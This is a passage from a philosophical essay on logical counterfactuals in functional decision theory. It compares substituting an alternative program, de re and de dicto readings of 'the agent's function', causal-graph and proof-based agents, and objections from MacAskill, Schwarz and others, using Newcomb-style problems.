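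The procedure also handles cases where searching for proofs failed. For the program that always returns Low, we substitute one that returns Med and get 2, or one that returns High and get 3. It doesn't matter whether the original program is complex enough to count as an agent. In Eisenstat's counterexample, a substitute that returns 1 gets 10, because PA is consistent. The misleading proof relied on inferring from the action that a proof search had succeeded, and that inference doesn't hold for the substitute because it doesn't search for proofs.

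The method also works with probabilities. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, we add a random error to the first call and run the model with A′(). The expected payoff is $11,000, which is also what Yudkowsky and Soares get from their diagram. We don't have to divide by zero, because A′() is certain to return 2. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* provides a formal precedent for altering a program and running the result. It treats programs as simulations, defines interventions on deterministic programs, and extends the definition to programs that use chance.

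However, the theorist has to settle the text of the model before substituting anything. A forum user called reavowed, who was exploring the same idea, showed that the procedure can otherwise produce any payoff. Suppose we may first rewrite U() as any program with the same output. Let D() be a program that also returns 1 but whose code differs from that of A(). We replace both calls to A() in U() with calls to D(), and add k × (A() − 1) to the payoff. Since A() = 1, the added term is zero, and the rewritten world still returns 1,000,000. If we now replace A() with A′(), which returns 2, the calls to D() don't change, and the payoff becomes 1,000,000 + k × (2 − 1). If k is −999,993, the payoff is 7, and other values of k give any other payoff. This is much like explosion, although every program involved is consistent. The procedure therefore needs a rule about which parts of the world count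 as f, and finding one is a large problem in itself.

### Changing only the act

Causal decision theorists also construct alternative worlds, which Leong calls decision counterfactuals, but they change only the act and its effects. If you defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the causal theorist works out what would have happened if you had cooperated by keeping your character and reasoning the same and setting the act to "cooperate". You are the kind of person who defects until the moment of choice, and then you "magically" cooperate. In a raw counterfactual, you would have been all along the kind of person who cooperates.

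Leong considers decision counterfactuals useful because they approximate raw ones. Making a different choice fit its past would require altering the person's earlier states, then whatever produced those states, and so on. This is a lot of work, nobody has the data for it in practical problems, and it usually wouldn't change the answer. For example, if you had taken an umbrella, you would have stayed dry, whether you picked it up for no reason or had always been cautious.

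The approximation fails when the earlier states affect the payoff in some other way. In Newcomb's problem, a different choice requires a different earlier self. The predictor would have made a different forecast about that self, and the forecast determines what is in box 2. The forum post *Decision theory* describes the same failure using causal diagrams. If an agent evaluates its options by intervening only on its own action, its programmer must give it a probability for the prediction that is independent of what it chooses, which leaves out the feature that makes Newcomb's problem unusual.

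Leong's claim that decision counterfactuals are inconsistent needs some qualification. If we replace only the second call in the Newcomb program with A′(), the program still runs and returns 1,001,000. This involves no contradiction, but it violates the stipulation that the predictor runs the agent's own program. Likewise, a defector who suddenly cooperates is impossible only given the laws that connect a person's character to their acts. So consistency alone isn't enough to justify changing both calls. We also have to require that the altered world still fit the description of the problem.

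Determinism raises a similar dilemma. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, argues that if the laws of nature are deterministic, standard theories of counterfactuals must reject at least one of two plausible claims about what would have happened if you had chosen differently: that nothing would have violated the laws, and that the universe would still have started out the same way. A decision counterfactual gives up the first claim, and a raw counterfactual that traces the change all the way back gives up the second. Gallow proposes an account that keeps both claims on a reading that holds fixed whatever doesn't causally depend on the choice. This might let causal decision theorists avoid last-minute violations of the laws, but it presumably wouldn't lead to the functional answer, because the contents of box 2 would still stay fixed.

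Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, agrees with Leong that a world with a different action must also differ in what led to that action. On his account, the three main decision theories differ in how much else they change. Causal decision theory changes as little as possible, evidential decision theory changes a great deal, and functional decision theory is in between. He would choose the theory that gets the best results and set the metaphysics aside.

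### Which function to substitute

Leong doesn't say how f′ should resemble f. reavowed looked for later work that develops raw counterfactuals into a full decision theory and found none. The condition f′(x) = b fixes only one output, leaving open what f′ returns for other inputs and how it works internally. The question "What if things had been different?" is ambiguous in much the same way. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* distinguishes four kinds of counterfactual, including causal, evidential and closest-world ones, and warns that they have different consequences.

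A constructed example shows how much the choice of f′ can matter. Let f be a function that takes a whole number n and returns 1, 2, 3 or 4. Its program is the single line "return 1", so it returns 1 for every input. The agent faces input 1, where it gets $10 for returning 1, $12 for returning 2, and nothing for 3 or 4. Somebody else has run the same function on input 2 and makes a second payment based on the result. This payment is $6 for 1, nothing for 2, $3 for 3 and $9 for 4. The agent actually gets $10 + $6 = $16. To find out what it would have received if f(1) had been 2, we could choose f′ in four ways:

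| Choice of f′ | f′(1) | f′(2) | First payment | Second payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (keep f) | 1 | 1 | $10 | $6 | $16 |
| Change f at input 1 alone | 2 | 1 | $12 | $6 | $18 |
| Most similar program | 2 | 2 | $12 | $0 | $12 |
| Program from a different history | 2 | 3 | $12 | $3 | $15 |
| Best policy that returns 2 at input 1 | 2 | 4 | $12 | $9 | $21 |

All of these worlds are consistent, but they don't agree on whether returning 2 is better than returning 1.

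If we change f at input 1 alone, the second payment stays at $6 and the total is $18, so the agent should return 2. This choice of f′ has the advantage of depending only on what f returns, not on how f is written. It also avoids a problem that Schwarz raises about FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose FDT recommends different acts in problems P and P′. If we can't hold its recommendation in P′ fixed when we suppose that it recommends something else in P, Schwarz says, an agent will sometimes choose an act in P because of the advantages of choosing a different act in P′.

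This method's weakness is that it depends on what counts as the same input. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem runs f on yesterday's description of the boxes, and the agent sees the boxes today in slightly different light. If we treat these as two inputs and change f only at today's, the prediction stays the same and taking both boxes appears to bring $1,001,000. We have to treat the two descriptions as one input to get the functional answer, and the outputs of f don't determine whether we should.

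The most similar program might be the one that requires the fewest changes to the source code. Changing "return 1" to "return 2" takes a single character, but it also changes the output at input 2. The total falls to $12, so the agent should return 1. But if the programmer had stored the outputs in a table with one entry per input, the smallest edit would change only the entry for input 1, and the total would be $18. The answer would then depend on how the programmer wrote the code, even though f is the same function in both cases.

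The closest alternative to f may also be an odd one. *Why would you do that?*, a page on Schwarz's blog, discusses what would have been the case if someone's shirt had been a different colour. We take it for granted that shirts don't change colour during the day, so we imagine that the person put on a different one that morning. The page suggests that we could similarly take it for granted that people who deliberate rationally act for reasons. This would exclude an f′ that returns b because of an arbitrary exception in its code, but we would still need an account of what to take for granted, which the example doesn't provide.

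We could instead ask which program the agent would be running if history had gone differently. Suppose the agent's owner nearly bought a rival program that returns n + 1. It returns 2 at input 1 and 3 at input 2, so the total is $15 and the agent should return 1. This f′ is at least a program that someone wrote, and the agent could plausibly have come to run it.

But a different history may change more than the program. Suppose a robot has taken the $10 bill over the $5 bill every day for years because it earned more that way. A history that produced a robot that takes the $5 bill might be one in which that bill came with a large prize. If we keep this history, taking the $5 bill looks excellent, but only because of a prize that the actual bill doesn't come with. The evidential agent that refuses to smoke makes a similar mistake. In Topper's version, which replaces the lesion with a gene,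 the agent imagines that its genes change to fit its action. We can avoid this mistake by moving only the program from the other history into the actual world, as in the table, but then we no longer have an explanation for how the program got there.

A policy specifies an output for every input, so the example has 4 × 4 = 16 policies. The theorist can run them all and recommend the best, which returns 2 at input 1 and 4 at input 2 and earns $21 in total. The best policy that returns 1 at input 1 earns $19. Leong recommends comparing policies in problems where one choice determines which further choices the agent will face.

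Comparing all policies removes the need to single out one f′, but it doesn't determine what would have happened if f(1) had been 2, because four policies return 2 at input 1, with totals of $12, $15, $18 and $21. An agent that can decide only about input 1 also can't get the $21, because its function has already returned 1 at input 2. The method therefore best suits a designer who can still choose the whole function. For judging a single output of an existing function, changing f at that input alone seems the most defensible method, provided there is a principled way to tell inputs apart.

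One could also stipulate a criterion instead of looking for the right one. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* takes a similar approach to FDT as a whole. It concedes that the theory may be under-defined and argues that theorists can build well-defined variants that achieve what FDT attempted. That may be enough for building agents. But when two stipulated criteria lead to different choices, as in the table, a theorist still needs a reason to prefer one.

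### Payoffs that depend on running time

So far, only the outputs of f′ have mattered. Leong describes a problem in which the payoff also depends on whether the agent's program runs for a short or a long time. Suppose, using made-up payoffs, that a fast program gets $4 for returning a and $7 for returning b, while a slow one gets $10 for a and $1 for b. If f is fast and returns a, it earns $4. A fast f′ that returns b would earn $7, but a slow one would earn only $1.

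We can't tell which of these applies from a list of f′'s outputs. Even if we change the output at x alone, we could write f′ to return b immediately, or to run f to the end first and then return b. Kocurek notes that for some purposes we may want to distinguish algorithms with the same inputs and outputs, but sets the complication aside. The same issue arises with the bridge guarded by a troll. If the troll punishes crossing under the chicken rule, a substitute function gets across safely if it crosses because it expects +10, but not if it crosses under the chicken rule.

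Leong thinks the problem about running time is fair in a limited sense, because a program could work out all four payoffs and then get the highest one by choosing what to return and whether to stop at once or wait. With the payoffs above, it would wait and return a for $10. Problems of this kind might still seem unfair, because FDT aims to do best on problems where the reward depends only on an agent's outputs or predicted outputs. Leong contrasts those with a problem that rewards agents for picking the first option in alphabetical order and punishes everyone else.

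He adds that this is only a first approximation. A program that can also handle other problems needs more code, which takes longer to run, and it may also spend time checking its calculations. It might then be too slow to qualify as fast, though this doesn't matter if slow programs get the best payoff. So whether an agent could have earned the $7 depends on how much it can calculate before it has to stop. An f′ that returns b immediately may be easy to write but a poor guide to what an agent with many other tasks could have done.

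### "This function" and "whatever function the agent uses"

Kocurek argues that functional decision theorists don't need impossible suppositions for most agents. His argument relies on an ambiguity in the phrase "the agent's decision function". The phrase "if the mayor were a doctor" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that the woman who is in fact mayor had studied medicine, or that the voters had elected a doctor. Philosophers call the first reading, about a particular person or thing, de re, and the second, about whoever or whatever fits the description, de dicto.

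On the de re reading, "the agent's decision function" refers in every world to f, the function the agent actually uses, so supposing that it returns b means supposing something mathematically impossible. On the de dicto reading, the phrase refers in each world to whatever function the agent uses there. The supposition is then false but possible, because the agent could have used another function. Schwarz suggests something similar when he asks why an FDT agent shouldn't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Some agents of that kind may not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that would matter.

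Kocurek thinks the de dicto reading arguably gives all the recommendations that defenders of FDT want. The agent still takes only box 2 in Newcomb's problem and still smokes when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The reading also suits people better, since most of us can't tell by introspection what function we use. If an agent is unsure which function it uses, its expected payoffs should reflect that uncertainty.

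The two readings coincide for agents that satisfy a condition Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let f be the function that the agent actually uses, and let F stand for whatever function it uses in the world under consideration. P(Q || S) is the probability of Q on the supposition that S were true. Writing F(x) for the option that the function selects, the condition is

P(F = f || F(x) = b) = P(F = f || f(x) = b) = 1.

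This means that the agent remains certain that it uses f when it supposes that its function, whichever it is, returns b. It also remains certain of this when it supposes that f itself returns b. The two suppositions then amount to the same thing:

1. Suppose that F(x) = b. The agent is certain that F = f, so it is also certain that f(x) = b.
2. Suppose that f(x) = b. The agent is certain that F = f, so it is also certain that F(x) = b.
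3. Each supposition makes the other certain, so they give the same probabilities to everything else.

Kocurek lists the assumptions behind this argument. Probabilities on a supposition must obey the usual laws and give the supposition itself a probability of 1. One may swap two names if they certainly refer to the same thing, or two suppositions if each makes the other certain. He regards these assumptions as modest. Counterfactual Robustness is more controversial, and it conflicts with Nolan's proposal about how to rank possible and impossible worlds.

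The de dicto reading doesn't help an agent that satisfies the condition. Kocurek suggests that a few people might satisfy it, such as someone who has learned their own algorithm through years of therapy or invasive brain scans. A decision theorist might also be so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. The most important case is an artificial agent that can read its own source code, because researchers developed FDT with such agents in mind. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they have their agent hold fixed, under every supposition, that it follows FDT.

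Reading its own source code does not clearly commit an agent to Counterfactual Robustness. I may know for certain which shirt I am wearing and still suppose that I had put on a different one. Similarly, an agent can be certain that it runs A() and still ask what would have happened if its programmers had installed A′(). Knowing its source code would rule out this question only if the agent also had to retain that knowledge under the supposition. It might have a reason to retain it if it wanted to know what this very code could bring about, but then it would be choosing the de re reading rather than being forced to adopt it.

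The de dicto reading also leaves f′ unspecified. In the constructed example, "the agent uses a function that returns 2 at input 1" is true in four of the five rows of the table, where the totals range from $12 to $21. To get a single value, an agent would have to decide how likely each of these functions is, or which is closest to f.

### Facts about another agent

A more basic objection is that the procedure answers a different question. The agent wanted to know what would happen if its own function, A(), returned 2. The theorist replies that U′() returns 1,000, which is a fact about another function in another world. The agent might reasonably ask how the outcome for an agent running A′() is relevant to its own choice.

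In the comments on his post, Leong acknowledges that he would have to explain why we should care about raw counterfactuals, but says this should be much easier than explaining why we should care about the inconsistent situations that paraconsistent approaches describe. In the post, he argues that a claim about what could have been must ultimately rest on a consistent model, because an inconsistent situation could not have occurred. This gives some reason to prefer facts about f′ to supposed facts about f returning b, but it doesn't yet show that facts about f′ answer the agent's question, since a consistent world can still be irrelevant to it.

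Replacing the function does answer a question that an outside observer might ask. Leong separates "What decision maximises utility?" from "What decision maximises utility for a utility maximiser?" An observer asking the first question can compare agents of any kind. His critic in the comments describes a decision problem as a "world with a hole in it", into which the theorist puts an agent. Someone choosing what to put in the hole needs to know how different agents would do there, so it is right to compare A() with A′(). But the critic is more interested in the agent once it is in place, when there is no hole left and the agent has to evaluate actions that its own code will never produce.

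Leong responds that an agent implements a decision that was settled all along, rather than making one. He would speak of shifting between counterfactuals instead of changing a decision. On this view, the agent can't do what A′() does, but it can still see that agents that return 1 end up with more than agents that return 2. This explains how one could approve of the agent's choice, but it is less clear how the comparison helps the agent reach it.

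The force of the objection depends on what we take the agent to be. If the agent is a particular machine, it would still be the same machine with different code, just as a person could have had a different upbringing. U′() then still describes what would have happened to that agent. But if the agent is the function f itself, replacing f produces a different agent. It is harder for defenders of FDT to reject this second view, because they speak of an agent as controlling every place where its function runs, including inside other people's machines.

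## Deciding what else changes with the function

An agent's function can matter in places the agent never sees. A predictor may have forecast its output, and copies of the function may be running on other machines. Anyone who supposes that f returned b, or replaces f with f′, has to decide what happens in all of these places. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore doubt that replacing the function gains much.

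Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT, called FDT′, in which the agent asks "What if I made my decisions using a different decision function?" The agent works out how much it would get if it used each function in a set of candidates, and then imitates the best. Its actual function, d, carries out this comparison and isn't in the set. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecast the output of d. If the agent imagines only that it runs some other function, the forecast stays the same, and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. To get the answer FDT gives, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like the candidate. They argue that this brings back the question of what would happen if d behaved differently from how it does.

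In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong says to substitute f′ "into all subjunctively linked processes". This answers part of the objection. The predictor in the altered world correctly forecasts f′, the function the agent there runs, rather than forecasting d as if it were something else, and nothing about this is impossible. But we can follow the instruction only after identifying the linked processes. Leong himself describes the problem of logical counterfactuals as working out which processes subjunctively depend on which, so his instruction assumes that this problem has already been solved.

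He does say that the links should come from a causal model that identifies the agent, together with a rule about which facts to forget, rather than from a model of dependence built directly from the atoms in the universe. This works well for a predictor who has studied the agent. If we put f′ into the agent before the predictor looks and follow ordinary causes from there, the predictor studies f′ and forecasts b.

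The causal model works less well where there has been no causal contact. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. They suggest that two species might also arrive independently at the same decision theory. Suppose a human agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an alien that runs the same function. No causal path leads from the human's program to the alien's, so we can't use the causal model to decide whether to replace both.

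### A graph with a node for the function

Yudkowsky and Soares's own procedure also takes the links as given. Their agent models the world with probabilities P. Some variables in the model stand for mathematical facts, such as the value of 6288 + 1048, and one stands for the output of the agent's decision function. Ideally, they would use an operator true(φ), which revises P to describe a scenario in which the sentence φ holds, even if φ is false. One could then ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false, or what payoff to expect if f(x) were b. But they say it isn't clear how to define such an operator.

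They replace it with the do operator from Judea Pearl's work on causation. This requires a graph G, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. The operation do(Z = z) sets Z to z by the kind of intervention used on Bayesian networks, which cuts the arrows leading into Z and changes only what lies downstream. FDT then recommends

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

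where x is what the agent has observed, V is the payoff and E is its expected value. The function appears on both sides because the model has a variable for the result of the very calculation the agent is performing. This is harmless, because the agent needs only a variable for the result and doesn't have to know its value in advance.

In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from the function's output to the act and the prediction, and another leads from the prediction to the contents of box 2. The act and the contents together determine the payoff. A separate variable represents whether the predictor is accurate, which she is with probability 0.99. If the agent sets the output to "one box", box 2 is full whenever the predictor is accurate. If it sets the output to "both boxes", box 2 is full only when she is wrong. The expected payoffs are, as before, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both,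 so the agent takes one box.

A causal decision theorist uses the same operator on the act instead of the function's output. This does not change the contents of box 2, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The two theories also treat observations differently. A causal decision theorist updates the probabilities on what the agent has seen, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on the node for its function's output given that observation. In this version of Newcomb's problem the agent has no observation to respond to, so only the first difference matters. Pearl has a well-developed account of how to find causal arrows by observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares have no such account for the other kinds of arrow, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

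Leong thinks this procedure is close to what he wants, because it changes everything that depends on the decision. He still counts it as supposing that f(x) = b. The variable stands for the output of one particular function, which in fact returns a, and the agent sets it to b without supposing a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept this description, since they want the agent to ask what would happen if "this very decision process produced a different conclusion".

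The calculation itself contains no contradiction, because the do operator discards whatever made the output equal a. We could relabel the node "the output of whatever function runs in these places", which is closer to Leong's view, without changing any of the numbers. So when a problem comes with a graph, the two approaches differ mainly over what the node means, and neither determines which arrows the graph should have.

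### What probabilities leave out

The agent can't work out the arrows from its probabilities, as a simple example shows. Suppose a fair coin has landed and is still covered. You guess heads, and it turns out to be tails. If you had guessed tails, the coin would still have been tails, and you would have been right.

Now add a variable that records whether the guess and the coin differ, which logicians call the exclusive or of the two. In this case they did differ. If you hold that fact fixed and change your guess to tails, it follows that the coin would have been heads. This is obviously the wrong answer, but the probabilities don't show why. If you are equally likely to guess either side, they are:

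| Guess | Coin | Do they differ? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | no | 1/4 |
| heads | tails | yes | 1/4 |
| tails | heads | yes | 1/4 |
| tails | tails | no | 1/4 |

The guess carries no information about the coin or about whether the two differ. The second and third columns play the same role in the table, so the table gives no reason to hold one fixed rather than the other. Holding the simpler variable fixed doesn't help either, because we could just as well define the coin as the exclusive or of the guess and the difference.

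We know from experience that guessing how a coin landed doesn't turn it over, but we have no comparable knowledge about the outputs of programs. Logical induction, the algorithm that assigns market prices to mathematical sentences, provides joint probabilities for those sentences but doesn't specify which depend on which.

The same choice arises in Newcomb's problem. When we change the act, we can hold the prediction fixed, which gives causal decision theory's answer, or hold fixed whether the predictor was right, which gives functional decision theory's answer. Yudkowsky and Soares's graph takes the second option by treating accuracy as a separate variable that the agent's output doesn't affect.

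### Disguised copies

Soares and Fallenstein explain why this kind of graph is harder to draw than a causal one. Both require a modeller to group many transistors or neurons into a single node. That node is the agent's action in a causal graph but the agent's algorithm here, and the modeller has to separate the algorithm from the physical processes that run it, wherever they are.

If the opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma runs a translation of A() into another programming language, with all the names scrambled, comparing the two texts won't show that they compute the same function. Programmers do sometimes rely on text alone. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament for programs that could read each other's source code. Many entrants cooperated only if they saw a particular string that meant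 "I will cooperate with you". Filan doubts that this quite makes sense but thinks such tricks can be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation. They are of little use for finding copies, since anyone can paste the string into a program that works differently.

Comparing outputs, by contrast, matches too many programs. If A() returns 1, so does the one-line program "return 1", as do countless others unrelated to the agent. A better test is whether two programs agree on every input they could receive. A faithful translation of the agent's program passes this test, while "return 1" fails unless the agent's program also returns 1 on every input. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have something like this in mind, because they count two calculators of different designs as computing the same function. But no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs agree on all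 inputs, and a program that agrees on nearly all of them still fails the test.

### Mirrors and rough models

Soares and Fallenstein's next example is an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. They draw a graph in which the opponent's action depends both on the agent's algorithm and on a random variable. With the payoffs from their Prisoner's Dilemma (3 for exploiting the opponent, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited), the agent gets:

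- for cooperating, 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- for defecting, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

So the agent should cooperate. If the opponent matched its choice less than 75% of the time, it should defect instead. An agent that regarded the opponent's choice as independent of its own would defect whatever the percentage. The agent therefore has to know both whether a link exists and how strong it is.

If the opponent's program runs A() and then reverses the answer one time in five, a theorist can replace the call to A() with a call to A′(). But the opponent might instead be a separate program that merely tends to agree with the agent. Then there is no call to replace, and a theorist can't tell from the 80% rate of agreement whether the opponent would have acted differently if the agent had.

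*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives two examples that show why it matters what else changes with the function. In one, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor uses only eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this sees no dependence between her choice and the prediction, so she takes both boxes. In the other, Death knows nothing about how an agent reasons and predicts which city she will be in tomorrow by looking it up in an appointment book. But if she thinks the book is reliable, she should think that its entry depends on her decision procedure.

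Neither predictor runs a copy of the agent. The difference is presumably that the book would have had a different entry if the agent had been going to choose differently, while her eyes would have been the same colour. This distinction is sensible, but it uses the kind of counterfactual we wanted the theory to explain. The paper also says that a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent should vary with her, and admits that FDT lacks the account of similarity this requires.

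Soares takes a more definite view of some rough models in *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022). He says that the person who has felt the wind on their face isn't inside the predictor's head, but that the person's decision algorithm for a simple problem could well be. He thinks his decision procedure controls what lies ahead of each of its instances, not that he personally controls the past. On this view, a model can leave out almost everything about a person and still contain an exact copy of the decision algorithm, which is the part that matters. This doesn't help with a model that gets the person's reasoning slightly wrong.

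William MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that such cases undermine FDT, because most ways of predicting someone don't involve anything like running their algorithm. The predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or might remember what the person did before. She also doesn't need to be very accurate, since with the usual payoffs, someone who counts the prediction as dependent on their choice should take one box whenever she is right more than 50.05% of the time. If FDT treats all of these as mere correlations, it recommends taking both boxes in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it. Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept this, but MacAskill answers that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her prediction.

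He also objects that FDT draws a sharp line where there isn't one. A series of physical processes could put money in box 2, starting with something as simple as a lesion and gradually becoming more like a person making a prediction. At some point a tiny change in the process would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by saying that errors in a predictor's model weaken the dependence without eliminating it. The value of each option could then change smoothly along the series. But this would require a measure of how strongly a process depends on a function, which nobody has provided.

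### Links that depend on what a player knows

In *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* (2018), Leong argues that links of this kind have more to do with an agent's knowledge than with the physical world. In Leong's example, two players each choose A or B, and they get 10 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Player 1 is going to choose A. Before choosing, Player 2 learns either that both players will inevitably make the same choice or that Player 1 will definitely choose A. Player 2 chooses A after either message, so both messages are true whichever one Player 2 hears.

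The two cases differ physically only in what Player 2 hears, but the message changes how Player 2 evaluates option B. If Player 2 knows that the choices match, supposing B includes supposing that Player 1 also chooses B, whereas if Player 2 knows that Player 1 will choose A, Player 1's choice stays fixed. In the current version of the game, B is worth 0 either way. In Leong's original version, players who made different choices got −10 each, so B would have been worth 0 after the message about matching and −10 after the message about Player 1.

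The links can also be one-way. Leong later added a version in which one player learns that the other will choose A, and the other learns that their choices will match. Only the player who learns about the match treats the other's choice as varying with their own.

One commenter objected that guaranteeing matching choices removes some outcomes from the game, so the two messages describe different games. The objection has some merit, because something must make it true that the choices will inevitably match. If both players run the same program, the message tells Player 2 about a connection that Player 2 could otherwise miss. If Player 1 is a machine that prints "A" whatever happens, the choices match only because Player 2 will also choose A, and Player 2 would be wrong to think that choosing B would change what the machine prints. The game shows that a player's view of the links depends on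 what the player knows, as does a player's view of anything else.

Leong would probably reply that no fact about the world could make such a view right or wrong. He says that, given exactly what happened, nothing else was possible, and that alternatives exist only relative to incomplete knowledge. This helps explain why two theorists might draw different graphs for the same situation, but it also makes it harder to say what would be wrong with a graph that links the agent to the machine.

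### Whether a process computes one definite function

MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which processes run the agent's function. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator displays 4 and the foreign one −4. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the sum. If it marks positive numbers, both calculators compute the same function in different notation. In MacAskill's view, whether they compute the same function depends only on how we interpret the display. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation, so FDT would recommend taking one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another.

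The example doesn't seem to establish this much. FDT requires only that the two calculators vary together, and they do on either interpretation. If 2 + 2 were 5, one would display 5 and the other −5. Similarly, a predictor might write "2" in her notes when her simulation takes one box. As long as she fills box 2 when she reads that note, the contents of the box still depend on what the simulation does.

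Another of MacAskill's arguments is harder to answer. Most accounts of physical computation require a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and there can be many such mappings, so many processes run many algorithms at once. Some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. Supposing a different output would then change the economy along with the prediction, and that change might matter more than anything in the boxes. Similarly, when MacAskill imagines the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he imagines radically different laws of nature, and perhaps no atoms. FDT's graph avoids both results if it has no arrows from the agent's output to the economy or to the laws of physics. Leaving those arrows out is reasonable, but the modeller has to make that choice.

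Schwarz is concerned with how far a change reaches, not with whether processes have definite functions. He notes that a supposition about what FDT outputs has no limits in space or time, whereas the suppositions philosophers understand best are about particular events. In his example, someone is deciding whether to have children, which would make their life miserable. But they have reason to believe that their father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, they would probably never have existed, and they would rather exist, even miserably. So FDT tells them to have children.

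A defender of FDT could question whether father and child give the function the same input. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the input includes the agent's beliefs, and a father in an earlier generation would have had different ones. But if any difference in beliefs breaks the link, almost no two people are linked, and Soares's rough model of a person isn't linked to that person either. The defender needs a standard that links predictors to the agent without linking the father to the child.

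Some replies accept the indeterminacy and try to make it less troubling. Yudkowsky and Soares say they speak of a function that several processes share only to simplify the exposition, and they take no position on what such functions are. Demski replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that FDT was partly vague by design, as an umbrella term for a family of theories. He thinks the problems behind the indeterminacy affect other decision theories too, and that FDT at least addresses them. One could also treat the links as part of an agent's subjective model, as many decision theorists already treat its starting probabilities. That fits Leong's view, though it means two reasonable agents could disagree about the links as well as the probabilities.

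The forum post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) continues the dispute. It repeats the example of the two calculators and discusses a reply that its author has heard from many functional decision theorists. They say that you can't tell whether you are the person in front of the boxes or the predictor's simulation. If you are the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to fill box 2, so ordinary causation replaces the logical link. The author answers that we can stipulate that the author is conscious and the simulation isn't. A commenter calls this false and points out that people often make decisions based on their beliefs about how others decide, which suggests that people can recognise some of these links in practice. The reply about simulations doesn't apply to an appointment book or any other method that simulates nobody.

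### Letting a proof find the copies

An agent that searches for proofs doesn't need a graph or a list of its copies. If the predictor runs a scrambled translation of A(), a proof about the payoff has to show that the two programs give the same output.

The proofs also determine what stays fixed. Let D() be an unrelated program that always returns 1. PA can prove D() = 1 by tracing its steps, so it also proves A() = 2 → D() = 1. If PA is sound, it can't prove that D() and A() return the same value, because it would then prove A() = 1, which the chicken rule prevents. For an agent with that rule, a process varies with A() if PA proves that they agree, and stays fixed if PA proves its output directly. With the predictor who goes by eye colour, the contents of box 2 also stay fixed, because her code and the colour of the agent's eyes are enough to prove that the box is empty whatever the agent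 does.

Suppose instead that the prediction comes from a rough model R(), an ordinary program that imitates the agent's reasoning well but is not equivalent to it. PA can prove what R() returns by retracing its run, so the agent treats the prediction as fixed, and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. Causal decision theorists give the same answer, but *Cheating Death in Damascus* holds that the model should vary with the agent in this case. If R() itself uses an oracle, PA may be unable to prove either what R() returns or that it agrees with A(), and the agent may then find no proof of what either option would bring.

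Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm also has trouble with random events, because it needs a proof that an action leads to a particular outcome, and no action guarantees one against the 80% mirror. A modeller can get around this by writing a U() that returns the average payoff. PA can then prove that cooperating yields 1.6 and defecting yields 1.4. But to write this U(), the modeller has to describe the opponent as a program that runs A() and sometimes reverses its answer, which already settles how the opponent depends on the agent.

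Besides these limits, the proof-based approach needs a halting oracle, PA is weak when agents search for proofs about each other, and spurious proofs can mislead an outsider. Replacing the function avoids these problems, and it can handle random errors and other people's programs, but only after somebody has marked every place where the function runs. Soares and Fallenstein want a general account of how changing one algorithm's output affects other algorithms, which would make both the marking and the search for proofs unnecessary. They aren't sure that one exists, or even that the question is meaningful.

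## When what is known already fixes the choice

Replacing the function only helps if some consistent world contains the option in question. The ordinary Newcomb's problem has such a world for each option, because the description leaves open which boxes the agent takes. But a description can include facts that settle the choice. In *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, Leong considers telling a player both that the other player will choose A and that their choices will match. Only A fits both messages, and he concludes that the decision problem is trivial.

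### A visible million

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is harder to dismiss. The agent can see what is in box 2. A predictor who is never wrong put $1,000,000 there if she expected the agent to take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise left it empty. The agent sees the million and must decide whether to take the $1,000 in the other box as well.

The agent can reason as follows:

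1. Box 2 is full. (The agent sees this.)
2. The predictor expected the agent to take only box 2 on seeing it full. (Otherwise she would have left it empty.)
3. The agent will take only box 2. (The predictor is never wrong.)

Substituting another function doesn't give the agent a second option. If an agent running f′ would take both boxes on seeing box 2 full, the predictor leaves box 2 empty, so that agent never sees it full. The altered world is consistent, but it doesn't contain the situation the original agent was asking about.

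Some people reply that the agent might be the predictor's simulation, so seeing a million doesn't prove that the real box is full. Leong answers that the predictor may be able to work out the choice by high-level reasoning, without fully simulating the agent.

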